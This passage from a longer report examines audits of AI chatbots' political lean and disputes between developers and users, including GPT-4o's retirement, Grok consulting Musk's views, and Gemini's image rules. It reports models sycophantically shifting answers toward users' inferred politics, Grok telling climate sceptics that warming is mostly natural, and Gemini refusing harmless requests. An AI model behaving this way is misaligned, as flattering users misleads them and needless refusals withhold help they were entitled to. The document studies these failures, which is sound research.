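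The studies tested different versions of the models, so some of their disagreement may reflect real changes between versions. They also measured different things, and a model can describe Green politicians warmly but still give a careful answer about carbon taxes. A claim that a model shares its maker's politics therefore needs to specify which release and what kind of question it covers.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also told the models to be neutral, using a single line of instruction that any developer could add. Participants, especially Republicans, then saw less slant, and Republicans said they were modestly more interested in using the models. This counts somewhat against the theory that companies simply give customers what they want, unless the companies hadn't noticed the slant or thought the gain too small to pursue. People's stated interest in using a model is also weak evidence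 of what they will buy.

### When the asker is a conservative Republican

All these audits assume that a model has one political position to measure. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested this assumption by changing who appeared to be asking. They asked six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, questions from two political quizzes and Pew Research Center surveys, and collected 30,990 responses.

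For each Pew question, the researchers calculated whether the model's response was closer to Democrats' or Republicans' answers. They then asked the 500 questions that most divided the parties again, adding only an opening sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

When the models had no information about the asker, every model was closer to Democrats on at least 70 percent of the questions. When the asker was a conservative Republican, each model's share fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, and every model was closer to Republicans on most questions. On the Political Compass Test, one of the quizzes, five of the six models moved from the left of the scale to the right.

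Törnberg and Schimmel also gave the models 30 of the most partisan questions and asked which answer the person asking wanted to hear. Even with no information about that person, the models usually chose the answer that Democrats favour.

| What the prompt revealed about the asker | Questions on which the models' answers were nearer to Democrats | How often the models thought the asker wanted the Democratic answer |
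|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the models' answers showed accommodation, meaning that they changed with what the models inferred about the asker. A fixed political outlook, whether it came from programmers or from training text, would not reverse when the asker mentions a party. They also argue that the left lean found in ordinary audits is itself partly accommodation. When they asked the models to describe the person behind a question that gave no information about the asker, 94 percent of the descriptions were of a researcher, pollster or academic, so the models may have been giving the answers they predicted an academic would want.

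"As a conservative Republican, I want your view" could be read as a request to answer in character, in which case the models were following an instruction, not trying to please the asker. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains some of the change, but point out that the models named the Democratic answer as the one the asker wanted even when the prompt contained no such phrase. Experiments in which users reveal their politics more naturally can test the objection better.

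### Why progressives moved the answers so little

On Törnberg and Schimmel's main measure, the progressive cue moved answers only about one eighth as far as the conservative cue. This could be a ceiling effect, since answers already close to the Democratic position had little room to move left. It is also possible that models are more sycophantic toward conservatives, but the ceiling effect is a simpler explanation.

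Suppose 70 percent of Democrats and 30 percent of Republicans answer "yes" to a question. A model that answers "yes" is at a distance of 0.3 from Democrats, because 30 percent of them disagree, and no other single answer would bring it closer. If a progressive asks, its answer can stay the same. If a conservative asks and the model switches to "no", its distance from Democrats rises to 0.7. A model with an equal tendency to match each person's politics would therefore appear to accommodate only the conservative.

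Judging by the shares in the table, much of the asymmetry seems to arise in this way. If we take the middle of each range as a rough guide, the progressive cue raised the share nearer to Democrats from 73.5 to 89 percent, which is 58 percent of the way to 100. The conservative cue lowered it to 28.5 percent, which is 61 percent of the way to zero. The two effects were therefore almost the same size relative to how far the share could move in each direction.

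The one-eighth figure is also unstable because the progressive effect is so close to zero. When the researchers averaged four runs of the experiment, the progressive cue no longer brought the models closer to Democrats on average, while the effect of the conservative cue hardly changed.

Törnberg and Schimmel agree that a ceiling fits their results, and they use it to argue against the idea that training has taught models to resist conservatives. The models that leaned furthest left at the start moved furthest right for a conservative, with a correlation of 0.80, whereas a model committed to left-wing views should have moved less. But with six models, a correlation of that size just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Part of the correlation is also arithmetic, since a model that starts further left has to move further to reach the same position. The large change in every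 model's answers is much stronger evidence for accommodation.

### What remains of the default lean

If the default lean were mostly an attempt to please an imagined academic, it should shrink when someone else asks. Törnberg and Schimmel tried three askers with no stated politics: an ordinary American answering a survey, a retiree who had received a survey in the post, and a student doing civics homework. The answers given to the student were almost identical to the default. The answers given to the retiree and the ordinary American moved right, but only about 7 percent as far as those given to the conservative Republican.

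The models' reports about what the asker wanted are also hard to interpret. Each model guessed the asker's preferred answer and gave its own in the same reply, so the guess may have been based on the answer it was about to give. The researchers also asked the models to rate the default asker's likely politics from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), and the average was 3.9, almost exactly in the middle. Trying to please a centrist would not obviously lead a model to choose a Democratic answer.

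Most of a model's default political lean seems to remain when users don't state their politics, but that lean would be a misleading guide to what the model tells users who say they are conservative.

Part of this remaining lean may have little to do with anybody's outlook. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, which tested seven openly available models in 14 languages, found that larger models were consistently further towards the libertarian left. A company that enlarges its model to make it more capable could therefore shift its politics by accident. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that closed models were markedly more progressive on cultural questions than models that anyone can download. This may be because companies with closed models put more effort into post-training or worry more about offending a mass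 audience, but the comparison can't show which.

Some answers may also count as left-leaning only because of how an audit scores them. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* criticises a *Washington Post* test for this. For example, a model that doubts the benefits of tariffs may be following the economic evidence, which most Republicans used to cite. The objection applies less to the surveys by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall and by Stray and colleagues, who mainly chose questions that facts alone can't settle.

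### Chameleons in Brazil

Models adapt to users' politics outside the United States too. La Banca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization*, describes "LLMs are ideological chameleons", a State University of Campinas study published in *Scientific Reports*. The researchers asked 21 models about disputed issues in Brazil under three conditions: no information about the user, a left-wing user and a right-wing user.

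Without information about the user, 20 of the 21 models fell to the left of the midpoint, some only just. The exception was Grok 4.1. When given the user's politics, all 21 moved towards them. The researchers' "chameleon index" measures how far each model moved. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B moved least, and Google's Gemma 3 27B and OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano moved most. Model size alone did not explain the differences.

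The models adapted more on public safety and the economy than on corruption, justice and democratic institutions. The researchers suspect that developers' safety rules keep answers steady on the last three subjects, because companies don't want their models to undermine trust in elections or courts. If so, developers may already be limiting how far models adapt to users, even where they didn't intend them to adapt.

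### Which users get an answer

An audit that records only the opinions a model gives misses the people it refuses to give an opinion to. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) also counted refusals, using 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, Google's Gemma 4, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

The scripts never named a party. In the conversations about abortion, for instance, the user gradually revealed a view over several turns, then asked, "So should abortion be legal?", and pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda randomly assigned the user's view, which ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. Other conversations dealt with Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism, and whether pineapple belongs on pizza. As a baseline, some users revealed no view beforehand. Two language models scored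 the answers and counted a reply as a refusal if it set out both sides without endorsing either.

This design largely avoids the objection about answering in character, because the users only expressed opinions. The systems still inferred the users' politics, and on abortion, Catalan independence and climate change, every system could place users in the right order along the political scale.

All six systems mirrored users on pizza, but they behaved very differently on abortion. The scores below run from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases) and exclude refusals.

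| System | Share of abortion answers refused | Average answer to strong liberals | Average answer to strong conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 8.40 | 4.82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 8.21 | 0.09 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 8.35 | 6.65 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 4.05 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | – | – |

Claude refused to take a position 92 percent of the time. It took one in 35 percent of its answers to strong conservatives, but in 5 percent or less of its answers to anyone else. Its positions were mostly moderate, so an average would make it look neutral and hide this difference between users.

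GPT-5.5 gives the strongest evidence because it answered nearly everyone. The other systems' averages come from the minority of conversations in which they took a side, and for most of them Timoneda can't rule out that the pattern would disappear if they had answered the questions they refused. GPT-5.5's results also support the ceiling explanation for Törnberg and Schimmel's findings. Its answers to users who had revealed nothing averaged 6.79, which left room to move in either direction, and they shifted by similar amounts for strong liberals (1.6 points) and strong conservatives (2.0 points).

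Most systems gave everyone the same answer where the facts or the moral judgement are settled. All six condemned Nazism, even to a user who sympathised with it. On climate change, four systems stated the scientific consensus to everyone, but Gemma took a position in only about half of its answers to sceptics. Grok scored 9.64 out of 10 for agreement with the consensus when it had no information about the user and 6.78 when the user was a strong sceptic. About a quarter of its answers to sceptics described the warming as mostly natural and the threat as exaggerated.

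Grok was also the only system whose answers about gun control depended on what the user had said about abortion. It apparently used the user's view on one subject to predict what they would like to hear on the other.

### Whether mirroring is a developer's choice

A model that mirrors its users expresses values close to those of whoever is using it. This seems to be the most direct way for consumers to shape a model's values, since they don't need to buy anything, complain or leave ratings. But the developer may have decided that the model should adapt to its users, and on which subjects.

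Timoneda argues that the developer decides whether a system mirrors its users. Every system mirrored users on pizza, so a system that refuses to take sides on abortion must be able to mirror them there too, but doesn't. The scripts were the same for every system, so differences between users can't explain why GPT-5.5 answered and Gemma refused. Each kind of response carries a risk for the company. Journalists can quote a direct answer as the company's opinion, an agreeable answer may look like manipulation if people compare their answers, and a refusal is unhelpful. Companies that face different critics, laws and customers may weigh these risks differently.

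The experiment shows that the difference comes from the systems, but not that anyone chose it. People write about pizza and abortion very differently online, so a model could pick up some of its caution from its training text. Raters who like agreement can also teach a model to agree without any manager asking for it. Timoneda notes that neither OpenAI's Model Spec nor Anthropic's published statement on political even-handedness explains how a system should treat a user whose politics it has inferred. Both companies say they want balance, but Claude answered strong conservatives far more often than strong liberals, which seems unlikely to have been deliberate.

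The companies' own tests would probably miss this. OpenAI uses about 500 prompts, written in five versions with different slants, and Anthropic uses paired prompts that ask for opposing positions. Both tests use single questions, so they don't show how a system treats someone who has been chatting about their beliefs for ten minutes.

Mirroring therefore probably begins at most companies as a by-product of training, and developers then limit it on the subjects that worry them. Now that audits have measured it, developers who leave it in place are also making a decision, as with GPT-4o's ranking of lives. Timoneda suggests that companies report, for each subject, how many users get an answer, whether that number depends on users' politics, how closely the answers follow users' views, and what a refusal conveys. La Banca quotes one of the Brazilian researchers, who has a simpler remedy and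 advises users to ask for the arguments on both sides.

Customers might not punish a company that stopped mirroring them. Stray and colleagues compared one-sided answers with balanced ones that gave a paragraph to each side. On a scale from 0 to 1, people on the liberal side of an issue rated answers that agreed with them at 0.75 and balanced ones at 0.69, and people on the conservative side rated them at 0.74 and 0.68. The gap was much larger on some subjects, such as abortion, where approval among the conservative side fell by 26 percent, apparently because some people objected to seeing the other side at all.

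Paid participants gave these ratings to single answers, and they had less reason than regular users to want a chatbot that agrees with them. Even so, the small average difference suggests that customers leave developers considerable freedom to decide how much their models mirror people.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The audits vary the system or the user but never the people who build the system or the customers they build it for. An experiment could vary all of these separately. Researchers would recruit many teams, some liberal and some conservative, to turn the same small base model into a chatbot, which would keep the base model's training text constant. They would then tell each team, at random, that its customers were mostly liberal or mostly conservative. Each team would write its own rules, choose example answers and train its version under the same laws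 and with the same budget.

Auditors would question each finished chatbot without revealing anything about themselves. The invented results below give the average position of the chatbots in each group, from 0 (liberal) to 1 (conservative).

| Team | Expects liberal customers | Expects conservative customers |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Conservative | 0.45 | 0.55 |

In this example, the teams' own politics shift the result by 0.15, slightly more than the 0.10 shift from the expected customers. Identical rows would mean that the developers' outlook had no effect, and identical columns would mean that the expected customers had none. The base model's text is the same for everyone, so it could explain why all four averages are low or high but not why they differ.

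The auditors would then repeat the questions in conversations like Timoneda's, posing as liberals in some and as conservatives in others. If every chatbot's answers to the two groups differed by about 0.3, the mirroring would probably come from the base model or from training methods that all the teams share. If the difference were 0.5 for some teams' chatbots and 0.1 for others, the teams' decisions would have to be responsible, and their written rules might show whether they intended the mirroring.

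Volunteers with a small model would not behave exactly like the staff of a large company, and a description of customers would put less pressure on them than falling sales. A longer version could release the chatbots to paying users and let the teams revise them every month. If liberal and conservative teams with the same kind of customers gradually produced similar chatbots, the market would be overriding the teams' politics. If the chatbots remained different without losing users, the teams would have the same freedom Sinclair had with its television viewers.

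Auditors can also learn from changes that companies make anyway, such as a new owner, new rules or a launch in another country, if the auditors tested the product beforehand. Timoneda had run the abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026, five months before the main study. When it answered, Grok 3 adapted to users on both sides, while Grok 4.3 adapted only to conservatives. With refusals counted as neutral, the average position moved only from 5.10 to 4.72, so an ordinary audit would have found little change. The comparison can't show whether xAI intended the shift, and nobody can repeat it because Grok 3 is no longer available.

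## Who prevails when developers and users want different things

When developers and users agree, a product looks the same whichever of them has more influence. Disputes are better evidence of who prevails, provided it is clear what each side wanted and what the company then did.

### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, which had been the default for 451 days. OpenAI wanted one system that would pick a suitable model for each request. Many users wanted the old model back because they had built their work around it or missed its personality. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Three days after the launch, Sam Altman promised to bring the model back. He also called its sudden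 removal a mistake.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts that carried the hashtag #Keep4o between 6 and 14 August. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten themes it contained. About 13 percent described practical dependence, such as a creative business that used GPT-4o as a partner, and about 27 percent described emotional attachment. One user had a companion called Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Nearly 59 percent of the posts fitted none of the themes.

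Lai also examined why private disappointment became a campaign. Among posts that mentioned losing a choice, 27.7 percent also used the language of rights, such as consent or a say in the company's decisions, compared with 14.9 percent of other posts. Posts about lost choice were not clearly more likely to express grief or friendship. This correlation can't show that losing the choice caused the protest, and someone who complains about a lost choice is already close to claiming a right to choose. The posts came from only 381 accounts.

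OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers but kept some control over when they could use it. In late September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model, regardless of which model the user had picked (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*).

OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so 0.1 percent could have been about 700,000 people. That percentage also appears to include users on the free plan, who couldn't select the model. If 5 percent of users could select it, 2 percent of those users chose it each day.

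Wu collected 61,846 #Keep4o posts in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026, and found that posting peaked around GPT-4o's retirement. OpenAI therefore resisted a larger protest than the one it had given in to, at least on X. The commercial explanation is that most users had moved to GPT-5.2 by then, so refusing the rest cost little. Few protesters seemed ready to leave, since only 2.3 percent of the posts Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives. Under the profit formula described earlier, a company has little reason to please customers who will stay anyway.

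The other explanation is that OpenAI's staff wanted the model gone. The company had listed less "emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, and in November a member of its technical staff wrote that GPT-4o was insufficiently aligned and that he hoped it would die soon. The retirement is consistent with both explanations, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. The reversal in August is better evidence, because OpenAI changed its plans and users' anger is the only obvious reason.

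Whether users won in the end depends on what they had valued. OpenAI said their feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including the models' personality, their help with creative work, and new controls over style and warmth. Of the posts in Wu's collection that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 30.6 percent cited its style or the quality of its answers, and 36.7 percent cited trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship. (A post could give two reasons, and GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, did the sorting, so the shares are approximate.)

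A warmth setting may satisfy people who liked the style, but it doesn't bring Rui back. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some users of AI companions grieve even when a company only updates the companion's personality. The protesters gained six months and some lasting influence over tone, but OpenAI kept the power to decide which models exist.

### Grok and Elon Musk's opinions

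Musk wanted Grok to be "anti-woke" and had complained that it parroted "legacy media". On 7 July 2025, xAI changed the chatbot's system prompt. Fortune (2025) reported that users then noticed a shift to the right. One user said Grok cited the conservative Heritage Foundation when arguing that electing more Democrats would be harmful. Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the non-profit CivAI, attributed the shift to the new instructions. Grok's users didn't all want the same thing. Some accused it of bias, but Republicans were more likely than Democrats to pick it in the later choice experiment.

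Two days after the change, xAI released Grok 4, which sometimes looked up Musk's position before answering, according to *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (Associated Press, in The Star, 2025). Willison (2025), an independent AI researcher, described asking it a pointed question about a controversial topic and watching it search X for what Musk had said.

The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025) found no instruction to do so. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, xAI explained that when someone asked "What do you think?", Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that xAI had made it, so it searched for what the company or Musk might have said. A similar search caused a worse failure when users asked Grok for its surname and it found a viral meme online in which it had called itself "MechaHitler".

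According to xAI, the model had enough information to infer who owned it, and agreed with Musk for that reason. If that's right, nobody on the staff decided to give users Musk's opinions, and no customers asked for them. Outsiders can't check this account because xAI hasn't shown which part of the training produced the behavior. The company also had an obvious interest in calling it an accident.

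xAI responded by changing the system prompt again. It told Grok not to take its preferences from its developers' public statements, and added that a fix to the underlying model was under way. Customers gave it a reason to act quickly. Willison thought Grok 4 impressive but said that people buying software don't want it to turn into MechaHitler or consult Musk. So the owner's outlook best explains the push to the right in early July, and commercial embarrassment probably explains much of the retreat a week later.

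Later audits don't show that Grok reliably repeats Musk's politics. Americans judged its answers left-wing in 2025, while in the Brazilian study it was the only model that didn't fall left of the midpoint. These audits used different versions and questions, and they measured answers rather than searches. Still, they suggest that an owner can rewrite a model's instructions in a day without gaining precise control of its politics.

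### Gemini's images of people

Google added image generation to its Gemini app in early February 2024 and suspended it for images of people about three weeks later. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (Morris, 2024) describes complaints that the tool had shown historical figures as people of the wrong race. Critics, including Musk, called the company "woke".

Google had tuned Gemini's image generator to show a range of people. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) defended that aim by pointing out that Gemini's users live all over the world, and that someone who asks for football players may not want them all to have the same ethnicity. Critics thought the aim came from the politics of Google's staff. Both explanations could be right, since a team that already cares about diversity will readily believe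 that users want it.

The rule failed because it was too simple. Suppose it amounted to "vary people's ethnicity unless the user specifies it". This works for "footballers", but a user who asks for a medieval English king has effectively specified the king's ethnicity without mentioning it. Raghavan said the tuning hadn't allowed for such cases. He also said the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

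Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a note that the responses had "offended our users and shown bias" (Michigan Public, 2024). But not everyone who forced the suspension was a user. Musk owned a competing AI company, and anyone could object to the images on social media without opening Gemini. The suspension also affected users who had been happy with their pictures of veterinarians and teachers.

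Google's staff put the rule into the product, even if they were guessing at what customers wanted, and Google withdrew it because of public anger. The value behind the rule survived, however. Raghavan apologised for the errors but still argued that a general request should produce a range of people.

### Erotica and AI companions in 2026

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults. When people objected, he replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). Demand for such content was growing rapidly, so Altman and many potential customers wanted the same thing.

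OpenAI delayed ChatGPT's adult-content feature twice and shelved it in March 2026 after employees, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) adds that Grok's generation of illegal sexual images of children had alarmed investors, and that ChatGPT misjudged users' ages more than 10 percent of the time. Such errors could have given many teenagers access to the feature. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that it still had no launch date.

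Neither the values of consumers nor those of the developer fully explain this case. The developer wanted two things at once, and the people who prevailed included investors, who don't build the model and may not use it. Their concern may have been commercial, since a scandal could drive away more customers than erotica would attract.

In China, the government intervened with new rules on AI companions, which took effect on 15 July 2026. Alibaba closed the companion feature of its assistant Qwen the same day. ByteDance gave users of its assistant Doubao, which had 382 million monthly users in June, until 15 October to move their AI characters to a sister app, Maoxiang. One woman interviewed in Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) had exchanged over 35,000 messages with a character based on her ex-boyfriend and would gladly have paid to keep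 it. Some users uninstalled the apps or urged others to call the authorities and the companies, according to ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026).

China's rules don't ban AI companions for adults. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) explains that they forbid virtual partners and family members for minors, and require companies to assess the safety of services that offer adults ongoing emotional interaction. They also forbid "excessively catering to users", encouraging dependency and damaging users' real relationships. Work assistants and question-answering services are exempt. By removing companions from Doubao, ByteDance may have been trying to keep its main product outside the rules while continuing the companion business elsewhere.

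The maximum fine is only about $30,000, so fines probably mattered less than the regulators' power to order a service to stop. The state made the companies act, but the companies decided whether to close, move or adapt their services. Users had little influence on either decision, although there were many of them and some were willing to pay.

### Governments that set rules for a model's values

The United States government has tried, as a customer, to influence models' values. President Trump's Executive Order 14319 of 23 July 2025 set two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, covers historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and honesty about uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgements in the models' answers,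 unless the user has prompted those judgements or can readily see them.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) contains instructions for agencies on carrying out the order. Every new contract for a language model must require compliance, and vendors must supply their usage policies, model documentation, user guidance and a way to report violations. Agencies may also ask about system prompts, bias tests, and changes made to satisfy foreign governments. They can end the contract of a vendor that refuses to correct a violation. National security systems and models under free, open-source licences are exempt.

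Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and in May the Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance applying the principles to its own purchases. Vought's memorandum lapses on 11 December 2027 unless his office extends it.

The rule is weaker than its language suggests. *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that it doesn't prohibit any particular model and mainly requires vendors to provide information. Its ban on encoding ideology also applies only to what developers do "intentionally." Much of a model's political lean seems to come from training text and methods that nobody chose for their politics, so a company could truthfully say that it had not intentionally encoded any ideology and still sell a model with a clear lean. The general requirement of neutrality would cover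 that lean, but the memorandum sets no score a model must reach. It suggests testing with pairs of political prompts, which can miss a model that adapts to users over a long conversation.

China's rules require companies to build certain values into their AI services, so companies have to consider the state's values before anyone uses their models. Article 4 of the 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (English text from ETO AGORA) requires services to "Uphold the Core Socialist Values", an official list that includes patriotism and harmony. The measures have applied to services for the mainland public since 15 August 2023 but exempt research that doesn't reach the public. They remain in force alongside the 2026 rules on AI companions, which also require companions' training data to conform to socialist values.

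*价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin, 2026) finds a similar contrast in how the United States and China govern artificial intimacy. Xin argues that American laws treat AI as a neutral tool and let adults decide what kind of relationship they want with it, intervening mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm. China assumes that users are vulnerable and asks designers to protect them.

The federal rule is partly a case of consumer influence, because the government is a large buyer setting its terms and companies can decline to sell to it. But those terms come from a president's political programme, not from the preferences of the civil servants who will use the models. In China, a company can avoid the rules only by giving up the public market, so a model that reflects socialist values is poor evidence of what the company's staff or customers believe.

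### Businesses that write their own instructions

A business that builds on a model is a customer, but it can also set rules for its own users. Vought's memorandum mentions system instructions that an agency can customise and that are "additive" to those of the base model, so the customer adds to the developer's instructions without replacing them.

If a bank tells its chatbot to recommend only the bank's own loans, and a customer asks for the cheapest loan on the market, the bank will usually prevail, within whatever limits the developer has set on deceiving or harming users. The customer may never learn that the instruction exists, and might blame the developer for the bank's choice.

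Federal agencies often buy models through resellers, which may add their own prompts and filters or train the model further. Vought's memorandum therefore allows agencies to ask resellers what they have changed. An audit of a chatbot's public version can't reveal such changes, so it may be a poor guide to the version that a bank's customers or a government office use.

The same arrangement gives agencies an easy way to pursue neutrality. In the surveys by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, a single line asking for neutrality reduced the slant that people perceived. An agency could add such a line itself, and its values would then affect only the answers its own employees receive.

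### What personal settings leave to the user

Personal settings seem like a compromise, because users who disagree with one another or with the developer can each get different behavior from the AI. ChatGPT users can choose a base style such as "Friendly", adjust warmth and enthusiasm, and save their own instructions.

OpenAI decides everything outside that menu, including which models are available and which subjects no setting can unlock. CNA's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' amid legal pressure* (2026) describes a version with stronger safeguards, launched in August after complaints that ChatGPT had driven some users to suicide. According to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026), the company announced in October that it would give under-18s less practical information about weapons and apply some limits to users of all ages. Adults who disagree with the limits for all ages have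 no setting to change them.

Users who choose from a menu express a preference only among the options on it. Suppose a company lets users set an AI's warmth to 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 100 users, 30 want 0.2, 40 want 0.5 and 30 want 0.9.

| What users want | Number of users | Nearest option | Remaining mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

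The company could report that all 100 users had chosen their own level of warmth, even though 60 of them wanted to go beyond the range it offered. One clue in the usage records is that 60 percent of the choices are at the ends of the range. The company could check whether the range was too narrow by widening it and seeing whether those users moved past the old limits.

Differences between users' settings are good evidence of consumers' values, while the range of settings on offer reflects the values of the developer or the law. A user keeping the default is weaker evidence of consumers' values, because usage records can't separate people who like the default from people who never found the menu, as with the smart speaker's spoken reminders.

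Companies also tend to offer settings where they care least about what users choose. OpenAI gives up almost nothing by letting people adjust enthusiasm. It would be conceding something it had resisted if it let them stop emotional conversations from being switched to another model, and some GPT-4o users cared much more about the switching than about enthusiasm.

### The disputes that never become famous

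Nearly all these cases are well known because many people noticed a change and disliked it, so they are a poor sample of disagreements between developers and users. Suppose there are 1,000 disagreements, and users never notice 950 of them, so the developer gets its way. The other 50 reach the press, and the developer backs down in 30. Someone who studied only the press reports would conclude that users prevail 60 percent of the time, when the true figure is 3 percent.

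The sample can also understate users' influence. A company may drop a planned feature after trial users dislike it, and no journalist will write about it because it was never released. If there were another 200 such disagreements, users would have prevailed in 230 of 1,200, or about 19 percent.

The attention a dispute receives may depend more on how many users are involved than on how strongly they feel. Days before GPT-5's launch, about 200 people in San Francisco held a funeral for the Claude 3 models, which Anthropic had withdrawn. One mourner credited Claude 3 Sonnet with perhaps everything they had become. Platformer wrote that the mourners were easy to dismiss as eccentrics at the time. A week later, people with similar feelings about a much more popular product made OpenAI reverse its decision to withdraw it.

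Researchers could get a fairer sample by selecting changes before knowing how anyone reacted to them. They might take every entry in a year of a company's release notes, ask a random sample of users which version they preferred, and record whether the company kept the change. This sample would include the small changes that nobody protests. It would still miss plans the company abandoned before release, unless the company opened its records of what staff proposed and what trial users thought.
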